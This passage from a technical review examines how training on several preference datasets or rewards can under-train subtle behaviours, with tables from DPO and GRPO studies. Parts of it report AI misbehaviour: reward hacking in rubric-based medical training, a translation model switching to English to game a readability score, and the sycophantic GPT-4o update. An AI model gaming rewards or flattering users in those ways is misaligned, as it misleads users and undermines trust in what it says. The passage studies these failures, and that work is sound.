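Each first stage trains one behaviour alone, so it provides the control that Im and Li's experiments on pairs of personas lacked. Coherence ended 6 to 9 percentage points below its control, depending on the order, and PKU-SafeRLHF helpfulness ended 9 to 10 points below. The stronger behaviour in each dataset ended closer to its control. Verbosity was 2 to 6 points below, and harmlessness was level.

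However, a behaviour can fall short even without a weak signal. In HH-RLHF, the two signals were about equally strong, and both behaviours ended 6 to 11 points below their controls.

Every behaviour finished above 50%, so the shortfalls are cases of under-learning. In the first stage on HH-RLHF, however, training on harmlessness alone cut helpfulness accuracy to 38.1%, and training on helpfulness alone cut harmlessness accuracy to 41.1%. The second stage brought the reduced accuracy back above 50% in both cases.

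The results come from one random seed. The coherence test had only 422 pairs, which gives a sampling error of about 2 points, so most of the differences between the two orders are too small to interpret.

In UltraFeedback, training on either instruction-following or honesty also improved the other. Training on instruction-following alone raised honesty accuracy to 84.3%, slightly more than training on honesty itself did. The two sets of preference pairs must favour much the same responses, perhaps because GPT-4 supplied both ratings and a generally good answer scores well on each. This is encouraging for compatible behaviours, but it is weak evidence about calibrated confidence, because a rating of overall quality can hide whether a response's confidence is justified.

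### A higher mean with lower accuracy

In PKU-SafeRLHF, harmlessness training cut helpfulness accuracy from 67.3% to 57.4%, yet the mean helpfulness margin rose from 0.62 to 1.23. Accuracy is the share of pairs with a positive margin, so it can fall while larger margins on some pairs raise the mean.

In an invented example with ten test pairs, seven have a margin of 1.5 and three have a margin of −1.5 after the first stage, so the mean margin is 0.6 and the accuracy is 70%. After the second stage, six have a margin of 4 and four have a margin of −3, so the mean margin doubles to 1.2 but accuracy drops to 60%.

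Harmlessness training could spread the helpfulness margins by raising them for pairs where the more helpful response is also the safer one and lowering them where it is the riskier one. Both changes are large because the harmlessness signal is strong. Harmlessness training on its own had a similar effect, giving a mean helpfulness margin of 0.76 with an accuracy of only 51.4%. Sorting the helpfulness pairs by their safety labels would test this explanation, but Bhandari and colleagues did not do this.

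The researchers sorted pairs by how strongly the model favoured the preferred response after the first stage, using the average log-probability per token. When harmlessness followed helpfulness in HH-RLHF, the most favoured quarter of helpfulness pairs lost 0.093 on this measure, while the least favoured quarter lost nothing on average. In UltraFeedback, the most favoured quarter gained the most. The pairs that are hardest by this measure are therefore not always the ones that a later stage damages.

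### Side effects that add up

In *Shapley-Based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization*, Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues proved a result that helps explain these figures. It covers DPO and related methods when each stage uses the previous model as its reference. If every stage reaches its exact optimum, each dataset shifts the log-probability gap between two responses by a fixed amount, regardless of the earlier stages. These shifts are additive, so the order of the stages makes no difference.

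Real training stops short of the optimum, but the margins in Bhandari and colleagues' experiment are close to additive. Each sum in this table is the margin from a behaviour's own training plus the margin it gained or lost when the model trained only on the other behaviour.

| Behaviour | Own training | Other behaviour's training | Sum | Final margin as first stage | Final margin as second stage |
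|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF: harmlessness | 0.93 | −0.36 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| HH-RLHF: helpfulness | 0.73 | −0.51 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| HelpSteer2: verbosity | 4.05 | −0.36 | 3.69 | 3.78 | 3.78 |
| HelpSteer2: coherence | 0.93 | −0.01 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 1.02 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF: harmlessness | 14.07 | 1.32 | 15.39 | 16.93 | 13.18 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF: helpfulness | 0.62 | 0.76 | 1.38 | 1.23 | 1.58 |
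| UltraFeedback: instruction-following | 8.20 | 6.15 | 14.35 | 15.11 | 15.75 |
| UltraFeedback: honesty | 5.33 | 7.47 | 12.80 | 13.11 | 13.57 |

Thirteen of the sixteen final margins are within 15% of the sum, and the other three are within 30%.

This suggests that little of the loss in HH-RLHF is forgetting in the usual sense. Harmlessness training lowered the helpfulness margin by 0.50 in a model that had just trained on the helpfulness pairs, and by 0.51 in the original model, which had never trained on those pairs and so had nothing from them to forget. The harmlessness pairs seem to conflict with the helpfulness pairs regardless of which model training starts from.

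### Measured gradient angles

Bhandari and colleagues reached a different conclusion after measuring gradients. At several points in the second stage, they compared the gradient for the current behaviour with that for the earlier one. A cosine of −1 would mean the two gradients point in opposite directions. Across the eight runs, the average cosine ranged from −0.007 to 0.028, so the gradients were almost perpendicular. The researchers take this as evidence against direct conflict as the main cause of the losses, and suggest indirect causes such as drift in the weights or an imbalance in signal strength.

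If we take the cosines at face value, conflict in a mixture would also be unlikely. Under the condition derived earlier for two behaviours with equal amounts of data, a cosine of −0.007 means that the first step harms one behaviour only if the other's gradient is more than 140 times as long.

However, the UltraFeedback runs cast doubt on the cosine measurement. Training on instruction-following raised the honesty margin by 7.8 in the second stage, but the average cosine in that run was −0.001. Since the cosine did not reflect such a large benefit, it could also fail to reflect harm.

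Noise is a likely reason. A gradient from a small batch reflects the quirks of its examples as well as the behaviour they share, and the quirks of two batches are mostly unrelated. If the shared part makes up 5% of each gradient's squared length, a true cosine of −0.14 would be measured as −0.007.

The researchers also found that the second stage's weight changes were almost perpendicular to the first-stage adapter. This comparison is even less informative because LoRA starts half its matrices at random values. With the usual initialisation, the 224 random matrices in this model have a combined length of about $\sqrt{224\times 32/3}\approx 48.9$. The eight first-stage adapters had lengths between 48.8 and 49.4, so they consisted almost entirely of the random starting values.

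Other measurements found that training for helpfulness and training for harmlessness change a model's weights in partly similar directions. In *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025), the overall weight changes for the two behaviours had a moderate positive cosine. In *ORPG* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning on both behaviours at once, their gradients had a positive cosine through most of training, and conflicts appeared only late. Whether the two behaviours conflict probably depends on the data and the stage of training.

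### Training on both behaviours at once

Sequential training is only indirect evidence about mixtures. The second stage has no pairs for the first behaviour, so nothing in the data counteracts a decline in that behaviour, whereas a mixture keeps those pairs and gives them more weight if their margins fall. Bhandari and colleagues did not train a model on both sets of pairs together, which would have been the natural comparison.

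In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the paper that introduced HH-RLHF, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained reward models on mixtures with 0% to 100% harmlessness data, in steps of 10%. Training on one behaviour alone left accuracy on the other well below chance, much as in the later DPO runs. Larger reward models were less sensitive to the proportions and learned both behaviours more easily. This fits Gao and colleagues' finding that larger models can use more of the difficult pairs.

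In *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested separate, mixed and sequential DPO training on two models. They measured honesty as the share of 500 answers that contained no made-up content, and safety as the share of safe replies to 1,817 risky prompts.

| Training data | Mistral-7B: honesty | Mistral-7B: safety | Llama-3-8B: honesty | Llama-3-8B: safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
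| None (starting model) | 62.2% | 78.1% | 53.5% | 91.2% |
| Honesty only | 65.2% | 84.0% | 54.7% | 92.2% |
| Harmlessness only | 59.0% | 85.4% | 53.3% | 92.4% |
| Mixture with fixed proportions | 62.0% | 81.1% | 54.7% | 92.1% |
| Three stages in sequence | 57.4% | 80.8% | 53.2% | 90.6% |

With Mistral, training on the mixture kept about two fifths of the safety gain from harmlessness training and none of the honesty gain from honesty training. This is consistent with mixed training favouring easily distinguished behaviours over subtler ones, but the small share of honesty and harmlessness data could also explain it, since the mixture usually held ten times as much helpfulness data as both combined. A 3-point difference in honesty on 500 questions could also be chance, and Llama showed no such loss.

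Training in sequence reduced honesty more than training on the mixture did. The stages used UltraFeedback, then data on helpfulness and harmlessness, then helpfulness data. In the second stage, Mistral's honesty score fell from 61.3% to 56.4% and Llama's from 56.0% to 52.2%. However, the sequence and the mixture used different data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training in stages.

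Tamine and colleagues used matched data to compare training on all sources together with training on one source at a time. They trained SmolLM-135M, a very small model, with IPO, a relative of DPO that aims for a fixed margin. The two versions favoured different responses on 1.3% of held-out pairs when the training data had three sources and 3.0% when it had nine. The difference between the methods was only 1.2 to 1.4 times as large as the variation between repeated runs of the same method.

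This suggests that results from sequential training can carry over to mixtures, at least for compatible data. The sources were groups of UltraFeedback prompts from different origins, and all of them used the same kind of quality rating to determine the preferred response. The two methods could have very different effects on conflicting behaviours. The researchers did not report results by behaviour.

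Mixed training can also steadily worsen a model's fit to some preferences. In *No Preference Left Behind*, the minority's margins kept getting worse during training, though this was because too few labels supported the minority's preferences, not because the differences between responses were subtle.

*Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest recent case of one behaviour improving while another gets worse under joint DPO. Vu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on helpfulness and harmlessness together, using prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF and a budget of 1,800 labels from reward models, and compared methods for choosing which responses to label. With two existing methods, ActiveDPO and APO, harmlessness improved but helpfulness fell below its starting level. With the method they propose, both improved.

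The lower of the two rewards ended at 1.58 with ActiveDPO, 1.96 with APO, 5.43 with random selection and 6.74 with the proposed method. Every run used the same training procedure, including a technique for reconciling conflicting gradients, so the choice of pairs can determine whether joint training damages a behaviour.

On HelpSteer, the predecessor of HelpSteer2, the comparison methods mainly improved complexity and verbosity while losing helpfulness or correctness. This resembles the pattern Im and Li warned about, in which training favours an easily detected quality over more important ones. But the effect was small. The average scores of all four methods were within 0.2 points of each other on a scale of roughly 0 to 100.

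Vu and colleagues also tried leaving out every pair whose ranking differed between two behaviours. This lowered the average reward in all nine combinations of model and dataset. In one of these pairs, a user asks for help with a phishing website. One response only refuses, while the other refuses and offers guidance on collecting data legitimately. The bare refusal has the higher harmlessness reward, 18.5 to 12.3, but the other response has the higher helpfulness reward by a wider margin, 11.8 to −5.1. Removing the pair would take away an example of how to be both harmless and helpful in one answer.

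## Reinforcement learning with several rewards

Im and Li derived their ordering for DPO. They expect something similar in reinforcement learning, but caution that the theory may not carry over. The question matters because developers often train on several rewards at once, such as helpfulness, correctness and brevity. The length penalty that made calibrated confidence worse in Lamparth and colleagues' experiment was one such extra reward.

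DPO trains a model on a fixed set of answer pairs. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and learns from their scores, so it can only learn from differences between the answers it writes.

### From scores to updates

Policy-gradient methods make an answer more likely if it scored well and less likely if it scored badly. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, is a widely used version. Each update has four steps:

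1. The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, often between 4 and 16.
2. Each reward function scores every answer, and the training program adds up the scores to get a total $R_j$ for answer $j$.
3. The program subtracts the group's average total $\bar R$ and divides by the group's standard deviation $s$, which gives the answer's advantage, $A_j = (R_j-\bar R)/s$.
4. The update raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the rest, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

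The model then writes new answers and the cycle repeats. An older method, PPO (proximal policy optimisation), trains a second network to predict an answer's expected score, whereas GRPO uses the group's average score.

### How much each reward counts

In an invented example, the model writes four answers to the question about the obscure composer. Each answer receives one reward of 1 or −1 for polish and another of 0.1 or −0.1 for calibrated confidence.

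| Answer | Polish | Confidence | Total | GRPO advantage | Advantage if each reward is normalised separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polished, hedged | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09 | 2 |
| Polished, overconfident | 1 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Plain, hedged | −1 | 0.1 | −0.9 | −0.90 | 0 |
| Plain, overconfident | −1 | −0.1 | −1.1 | −1.09 | −2 |

GRPO makes the polished, overconfident answer more likely and the plain, hedged one less likely. The confidence reward barely changes the result.

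A reward's correlation with the advantage measures its influence. If the rewards are independent and reward $i$ has standard deviation $\sigma_i$, its covariance with the total is just its own variance, $\sigma_i^2$. Dividing by the two standard deviations gives

$$\text{corr}(R_i,A)=\frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_i\sqrt{\sum_j\sigma_j^2}}=\frac{\sigma_i}{\sqrt{\sum_j\sigma_j^2}}.$$

With standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, the correlations are 0.995 and 0.0995.

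The imbalance comes from adding the rewards together. Dividing by $s$ rescales every advantage in the group by the same factor, so it leaves the correlations unchanged. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proved a general version of the formula, in which the numerator also includes the reward's covariances with the other rewards.

Their version shows when a reward can lose ground. With two rewards whose correlation is $\rho$, the second reward's correlation with the advantage is negative when

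$$\rho<-\frac{\sigma_2}{\sigma_1}.$$

With standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, the update tends to favour answers that score worse on the second reward whenever $\rho$ is below −0.1. This condition has the same form as the earlier one for a first DPO step that harms a behaviour, with standard deviations replacing the lengths of the difference vectors and $\rho$ replacing the cosine.

### Rewards that rarely vary

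A reward's standard deviation may be small only because of its units, which a developer can fix by multiplying the reward by a constant. The problem is harder to fix when nearly all of the model's answers get the same score.

Suppose a reward is 1 for a hedged answer and 0 otherwise. Its standard deviation is 0.5 if the model hedges half the time, but only about 0.1 if it hedges 1% of the time. At the lower rate, about 92% of groups of eight answers contain no hedge. Every answer in such a group gets the same score, so the group provides no information about hedging. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) shows that, for a single reward with two possible values, the largest possible update from a group is proportional to the reward's standard deviation, even after GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. This result leaves out the penalty for drifting from the starting model.

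In the composer example, the starting model was about 3,000 times as likely to give the flat answer as the hedged one. If it wrote only those two answers, a hedge would appear in about one in 370 groups of eight answers. DPO doesn't have this problem, because the preference pair always contains the hedged answer.

Im and Li's persona task allows a more exact comparison. Give the model a reward of 1 for the right answer and 0 for the wrong one, and train only the output layer. If $p$ is the probability of the right answer to statement $x$, the policy gradient moves the "Yes" row minus the "No" row along

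$$\pm\,p(1-p)\,g(x),$$

with a plus sign when "Yes" is right. DPO's first step has the same form, but it gives every statement a weight of one half. Here the weight is $p(1-p)$, which is the variance of the reward among sampled answers.

If the model starts undecided about every statement, reinforcement learning begins with the same ordering as DPO, set by the distances and angles between representations. If it instead starts with a 50% chance of answering correctly for one persona and 1% for another, the second persona's statements get about 25 times less weight. In large groups, GRPO's division by the standard deviation reduces that factor to about 5. This suggests that variance among sampled answers adds to the effect of distance.

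The ordering may also be less stable than in DPO, because the model's answers change as it learns. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Preference Optimization Doing, How and Why?*, tested whether each stage of training moved Pythia-2.8B towards the answers it gave at the end. DPO's updates did so throughout, but PPO's were mostly at right angles to that direction and sometimes pointed slightly away from it. Variance at the start of training may therefore be a poor guide to what a model learns later.

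### Accurate rewards that teach slowly

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proved that low reward variance slows training even if the reward model ranks every pair of answers correctly. Let $V$ be the variance in reward among the starting model's answers to a prompt, averaged over prompts. Raising the expected reward by a fixed amount takes a time at least proportional to $V^{-1/3}$, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises this minimum tenfold.

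They tested the idea on Pythia-2.8B, using a strong reward model, ArmoRM, to stand in for people's true preferences. They made a copy of ArmoRM that kept its rankings but squeezed the scores closer together. They also trained five less accurate reward models and put all the rewards on a common scale.

The squeezed copy's rewards had a variance of 0.11 across the language model's answers. The five trained models had variances of 0.31 to 0.63, although they ranked only 59% to 66% of pairs of those answers correctly. Training with the squeezed copy raised the true reward much more slowly. After one pass through the data, a reward model's variance correlated at 0.83 with the gain in true reward, while its accuracy on the language model's answers correlated at −0.28.

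The comparison covers only a few reward models, and one of them was built to be accurate but slow, which helps explain the negative figure. Accuracy also matters more as training continues. With the less accurate models, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell.

Razin and colleagues trained on one reward at a time, so their runs resemble Im and Li's runs on single personas. They show that a model learns slowly from a reward that varies little, but they don't show that adding a second reward slows learning further.

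### Normalising each reward separately

Ichihara and colleagues' method, MO-GRPO, normalises each reward within the group before adding them:

$$A_j=\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{R_{i,j}-\bar R_i}{s_i}.$$

For $K$ uncorrelated rewards, each reward's correlation with the advantage is then $1/\sqrt K$, or 0.71 for two rewards. In the composer example, the polished, overconfident answer and the plain, hedged one both get an advantage of zero.

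They tested the method on translation into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy (a metric called BLEURT) and one for readability. The readability scores varied more throughout GRPO training. These are the results for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, including how often GPT-4o-mini preferred the trained model's translations to the starting model's:

| | Accuracy | Readability | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
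| Starting model | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50% |
| GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

GRPO reduced accuracy below its starting level. The readability formula penalised difficult Japanese words, and the model learned to avoid them by writing in English.

Ichihara and colleagues also tried dividing each reward by a fixed standard deviation measured beforehand. This prevented the problem too, which supports the idea that the scale of the rewards caused it. However, the flaw in the readability measure also mattered. In a similar experiment with Chinese, 68.7% of outputs after GRPO were not in Chinese, compared with 5.6% after MO-GRPO. With an added penalty for using the wrong language, those figures fell to 1.2% and 0.6%, and the win rates were close, at 71.5% and 74.0%.

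Their simulation of a choice between 50 options is weaker evidence. The noise in its three rewards had standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1, and GRPO was slow to improve the less noisy ones. But the same option was best for all three rewards, so the simulation shows that separate normalisation reduces the influence of noise, not that it protects a neglected goal.

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from NVIDIA, proposes nearly the same method for a different problem. Suppose two answers are scored on two pass-or-fail rewards. GRPO gives them advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 whether the better answer earns one more reward than the other or two more. GDPO normalises each reward separately, so the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71 for a difference of one reward, and −1.41 and 1.41 for a difference of two. It then rescales the advantages across the whole batch.

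They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to call software tools, with a format reward of 0 or 1 and a correctness reward between −3 and 3. The results are averages over five runs:

| | Tool-calling accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

The 0% is surprising because correct format is a simple rule that the model learned well with GRPO. Within a group, the division scales both rewards equally, so the difference must come from how much each group counts. When all the answers to a prompt are equally correct, only format varies, and the division enlarges that small difference to a full-sized advantage. Without the division, groups with large differences in correctness probably outweighed these groups.

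### What separate normalisation leaves unsolved

Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights are a problem when one reward matters more than another, as safety does compared with style. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of training logs, attributes the failure of a run that normalised five rewards separately to dilution of the correctness reward. If the five rewards were uncorrelated, the correctness reward would have a correlation of only 0.45 with the advantage.

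The method can also amplify noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that when a prompt's reward variance is small, dividing by its standard deviation makes the update noisier. A reward that the model nearly always earns still produces large advantages. If seven of eight answers pass a test, the one that fails gets an advantage of −2.65 from that reward, even if the failure hardly matters. If all eight answers get the same score, rescaling that reward can't produce a training signal.

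MO-GRPO also leaves conflicts between rewards unresolved. For two rewards with correlation $\rho$, Ichihara and colleagues' formula gives each a correlation of $\sqrt{(1+\rho)/2}$ with the advantage. Because this value is the same for both, neither reward outweighs the other. It can't be negative, but it approaches zero as the conflict grows. When they trained Qwen2.5-3B on a reward model that favours long answers and a second reward for matching a reference length, MO-GRPO moved the reward model's score only from 5.55 to 5.51 and the length score from 0.42 to 0.44, whereas GRPO raised the first to 5.81 and lowered the second to 0.36. Ichihara and colleagues consider staying near the starting model the best outcome here, but it also means the training achieved very little.

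Even when rewards are normalised separately, training on three or more can work against one of them. If two rewards each have a correlation of −0.6 with a third, the third is negatively correlated with the advantage. *RVPO* (2026) adds that a high score on one reward can still make up for a failure on another, which worst-case objectives aim to prevent.

The practical benefit also varies. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, trained coding models of four sizes on seven rewards and averaged their results on four benchmarks:

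| Model size | GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 26.0% | 26.0% | 28.1% |
| 1.5 billion | 35.6% | 35.4% | 36.4% |
| 3 billion | 43.3% | 43.4% | 45.6% |
| 7 billion | 47.3% | 48.9% | 51.5% |

GDPO clearly outperformed GRPO only at the largest size. CorrGRPO, the researchers' own method, did best at every size. It changes only the number by which GRPO divides each group's advantages, so within a group each reward has the same correlation with the advantage as under GRPO. The balance between rewards within a group was therefore probably not the main limit on GRPO's performance in this task.

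### The easier reward still comes first

The GDPO paper also contains the closest parallel to Im and Li's ordering. Liu and colleagues trained reasoning models on maths problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. With DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, both GRPO and GDPO reached a nearly perfect length score within about 100 of the 500 training steps. Correctness fell during that time, then recovered more fully with GDPO. GDPO's separate normalisation therefore improved the recovery but did not change which reward the model learned first.

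By the end of training, accuracy on AIME, a hard maths competition, was still below its starting level in all three models:

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% |

Some loss may be unavoidable with such a tight limit. Before training, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B exceeded 4,000 tokens in 91.5% of its AIME answers. On AMC, an easier competition, the same model's accuracy rose from 62.0% to 64.5% with GRPO and to 69.0% with GDPO.

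Liu and colleagues then tried to put correctness first by lowering the weight of the length reward. For the 7-billion-parameter model, weights of 0.75 and 0.5 hardly changed how often answers were too long. Only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect on AIME.

GRPO's normalisation may be one reason that lowering the length reward's weight has little effect. When every answer to a hard problem is wrong, only the length reward varies within the group. Halving its weight halves both the differences in total reward and the standard deviation, so the advantages stay the same. This can't explain the GDPO results, because GDPO applies the weights after normalising each reward.

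Giving the length reward only to correct answers was a more effective remedy. A short wrong answer then gets no reward, so training on a group of wrong answers no longer pushes the model to be brief. With this change, the 7-billion-parameter model's AIME accuracy rose to 57.7% under GDPO, above its starting level, and to 53.3% under GRPO. However, the share of answers exceeding the limit also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3% under GDPO and from 2.1% to 29.2% under GRPO.

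### Rubrics with many criteria

For open-ended tasks, developers often build the reward from a rubric, a list of criteria written for each prompt. A second model, the verifier, checks which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) argues that a model trained this way has an incentive to meet the easiest criteria. In a medical rubric, a correct decision about how urgently a patient needs care may earn the same reward as a reminder to drink water. The reminder is easy to add, but the decision requires clinical reasoning that the model may lack. The paper acknowledges that this argument is about what the reward encourages and does not prove what training will do.

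Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues report a result that fits this argument in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical questions, with a verifier that agreed with a panel of three stronger models on 92% of criteria. Panel members preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when using the rubric, but preferred the starting model's on 78.4% when judging overall quality without it. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

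The researchers sorted 12,956 criteria into those that require something to be present, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and those that are used to check for something wrong, such as a false claim.

| Type of criterion | Share of rubric weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something should be present | 90.2% | 27.6% | 42.5% |
| Nothing should be wrong | 8.6% | 51.6% | 49.6% |

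The model seems to have learned the easy behaviour and neglected the important one, but the criteria for errors also had less than a tenth of the weight, which could explain the result even if both types of criterion were equally easy to meet. Mahmoud and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational and suggest changing the weights as a next step. They do not report how much each type of criterion varied among answers to the same prompt, which is needed to apply the correlation formula.

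An inaccurate verifier makes the problem worse. With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of newly credited criteria early in medical training and 65% later. With the stronger verifier, the rate stayed between 15% and 21%.

### The GPT-4o sycophancy rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

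OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together reduced the influence of its main reward, which had kept sycophancy down.

Adding a reward can have that effect even if the original reward stays the same. If the new reward is independent of the original and varies as much, the original reward's correlation with the total falls from 1 to 0.71. If the rewards conflict, it falls further.

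However, the case does not show that the model learned agreeableness because it was easier to distinguish. OpenAI notes that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, so the new reward may simply have taught the model to agree. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It did not publish the reward weights or variances, or any comparison with a model trained without the thumbs ratings.

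OpenAI's tests before release didn't measure sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because its other evaluations looked good and users in a small trial liked it.

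## Giving weakly learned behaviours more weight

If tests show that a model is learning a behaviour less well than others, the developer can give that behaviour more weight in training by adding or repeating preference pairs for it, or by multiplying the loss on those pairs by a number greater than one.

### What equal progress costs

In the idealised equation, behaviours that do not affect each other progress at a speed proportional to their share of the data times their squared distance. If refusal has four times the distance of calibrated confidence, equal speeds require sixteen confidence pairs for every refusal pair. This table gives the margins at $t=1$ in the earlier example for different ways of dividing the same total weight:

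| Share of weight: clear / subtle | Clear behaviour: margin | Subtle behaviour: margin |
|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 2.66 | 0.44 |
| 20% / 80% | 1.73 | 0.66 |
| 6% / 94% (equal speeds) | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0% / 100% | 0 | 0.79 |

Shifting weight to the subtle behaviour equalises progress mostly by slowing the clear one. Raising the subtle behaviour's share of the weight from half to all only doubles its speed, and its margin still falls just short of the 0.8 at which the composer answer flips. The 20/80 split gives the subtle behaviour about 70% of the improvement that equal speeds would, while slowing the clear one much less. To speed up one behaviour without slowing the other, a developer has to add weight instead of moving it. For the subtle pairs, this amounts to a higher learning rate, which carries the usual risk of damaging the model.

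Reweighting can achieve more when the subtle behaviour starts with a small share of the data, but each of its pairs then needs a large weight. With 9,000 refusal pairs and 1,000 confidence pairs, each confidence pair must count 144 times as much as a refusal pair for the model to learn both behaviours at the same speed. The model may memorise the confidence pairs instead of learning when to hedge, and any wrong label among them also counts 144 times as much.

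Random label errors weaken the signal itself. If a share $\epsilon$ of a behaviour's labels point the wrong way, the average push along its difference vector shrinks by a factor of $1-2\epsilon$. A 20% error rate leaves 60% of the push, and a 50% rate leaves nothing to amplify. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, describes a corrected loss that undoes the bias on average:

$$L_{\text{robust}}=\frac{(1-\epsilon)\,L-\epsilon\,L_{\text{reversed}}}{1-2\epsilon},$$

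where $L_{\text{reversed}}$ is the DPO loss with the two responses swapped. The correction requires an estimate of $\epsilon$, which the textbook puts between 5% and 20% for most human labels. Subtle behaviours may well have higher rates, because annotators also find faint differences harder to judge. *When Data is the Algorithm* offers some support. In four of five open datasets, a reward model agreed with the marked preference on only 70–80% of pairs, but it agreed more often on code, where faults are easier to see. Some of those disagreements are probably the reward model's own mistakes.

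When two behaviours conflict, extra weight can also change which one training harms. Without the extra weight, the first step harmed the subtle behaviour when the cosine was below −0.25. If the subtle behaviour has 16 times the clear one's share, the first step harms the clear behaviour below that same cosine. A developer trying to protect calibrated confidence could therefore weaken refusals.

### Worst-group training

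Fixed weights soon go out of date, because the distances change as the model trains. Worst-group training adjusts the weights along the way. Researchers first developed it for problems such as image classification, under the name group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO). It replaces the average loss with the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\min_\pi\ \max_g\ L_g(\pi).$$

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, applied this to DPO and IPO. They call the method GRPO, but it is unrelated to the reinforcement-learning method of that name. In simplified form it works like this:

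1. Give every group the same weight.
2. Measure the loss $L_g$ of each group.
3. Multiply each group's weight by $e^{\eta L_g}$, where $\eta$ is a step size, and rescale the weights so that they sum to one.
4. Take a training step on the weighted loss, then return to step 2.

At $t=1$ in the idealised mixture, the losses were 0.07 for the clear behaviour and 0.50 for the subtle one. With $\eta=1$, one round raises the subtle behaviour's weight from 50% to 61%. Ten rounds at those losses would raise it to 99%, although in practice the subtle behaviour's loss would fall and the shift would slow.

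One of Ramesh and colleagues' simulations comes close to testing the problem that Im and Li described. Two groups had the same amount of data but different distributions of responses. Ramesh and colleagues note that groups whose responses are further apart are easier to distinguish and learn. Weighting by group size made no difference because the groups were equal in size, but worst-group training lowered the higher of the two groups' losses. The simulation used only 300 preference pairs and a small linear model.

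They also trained Gemma-2B on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. Compared with ordinary IPO, the worst-group version raised the lowest accuracy among the five countries and narrowed the gap between their losses. It appears to have given more weight to Egypt and Japan, which had 570 and 712 examples. China had only 309, so the method was not simply compensating for small groups.

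The weakest groups did improve in this experiment, which a better average alone would not show. But the groups were nationalities, and accuracy measured whether the model ranked two given options correctly, so neither result shows that a model would start to hedge in its own answers. Ramesh and colleagues also warn that focusing on the worst group can lower average performance, and they suggest minimising a blend of the average and worst-group losses. *TPO* (2026) develops a hierarchical form of Group DRO for DPO.

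### When the groups have no labels

Worst-group training requires knowing which group each pair belongs to, and most preference datasets don't record this. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) infers the groups from people's choices. It starts with several reward models, assigns each user to the one that best predicts that user's preferences, retrains each model on its assigned users, and repeats the last two steps. Each round of reinforcement learning then improves the expected reward of whichever group currently has the lowest.

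They tested this on Tulu2-7B with two groups of simulated users who wanted different kinds of answers. For comparison, they trained single reward models on mixtures with different proportions of the two groups. Win rates are against the starting model:

| Training | Reward accuracy: group A | Reward accuracy: group B | Win rate: group A | Win rate: group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward, 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 56.0% | 52.0% |
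| Single reward, 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 57.8% | 44.0% |
| Single reward, 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 55.1% | 45.1% |
| MaxMin | – | – | 57.5% | 60.0% |

The single reward model performed poorly for group B only when B was in the minority, so the cause was B's share of the data, not that its preferred behaviour was hard to distinguish. MaxMin's reward models appear to have been trained on evenly divided users, so the 1:1 row is the fair comparison. MaxMin beat the single model in that row for both groups, and did so on two other datasets, but usually by only one to three percentage points. With 50 test prompts, even the 8-point difference for group B could be due to chance.

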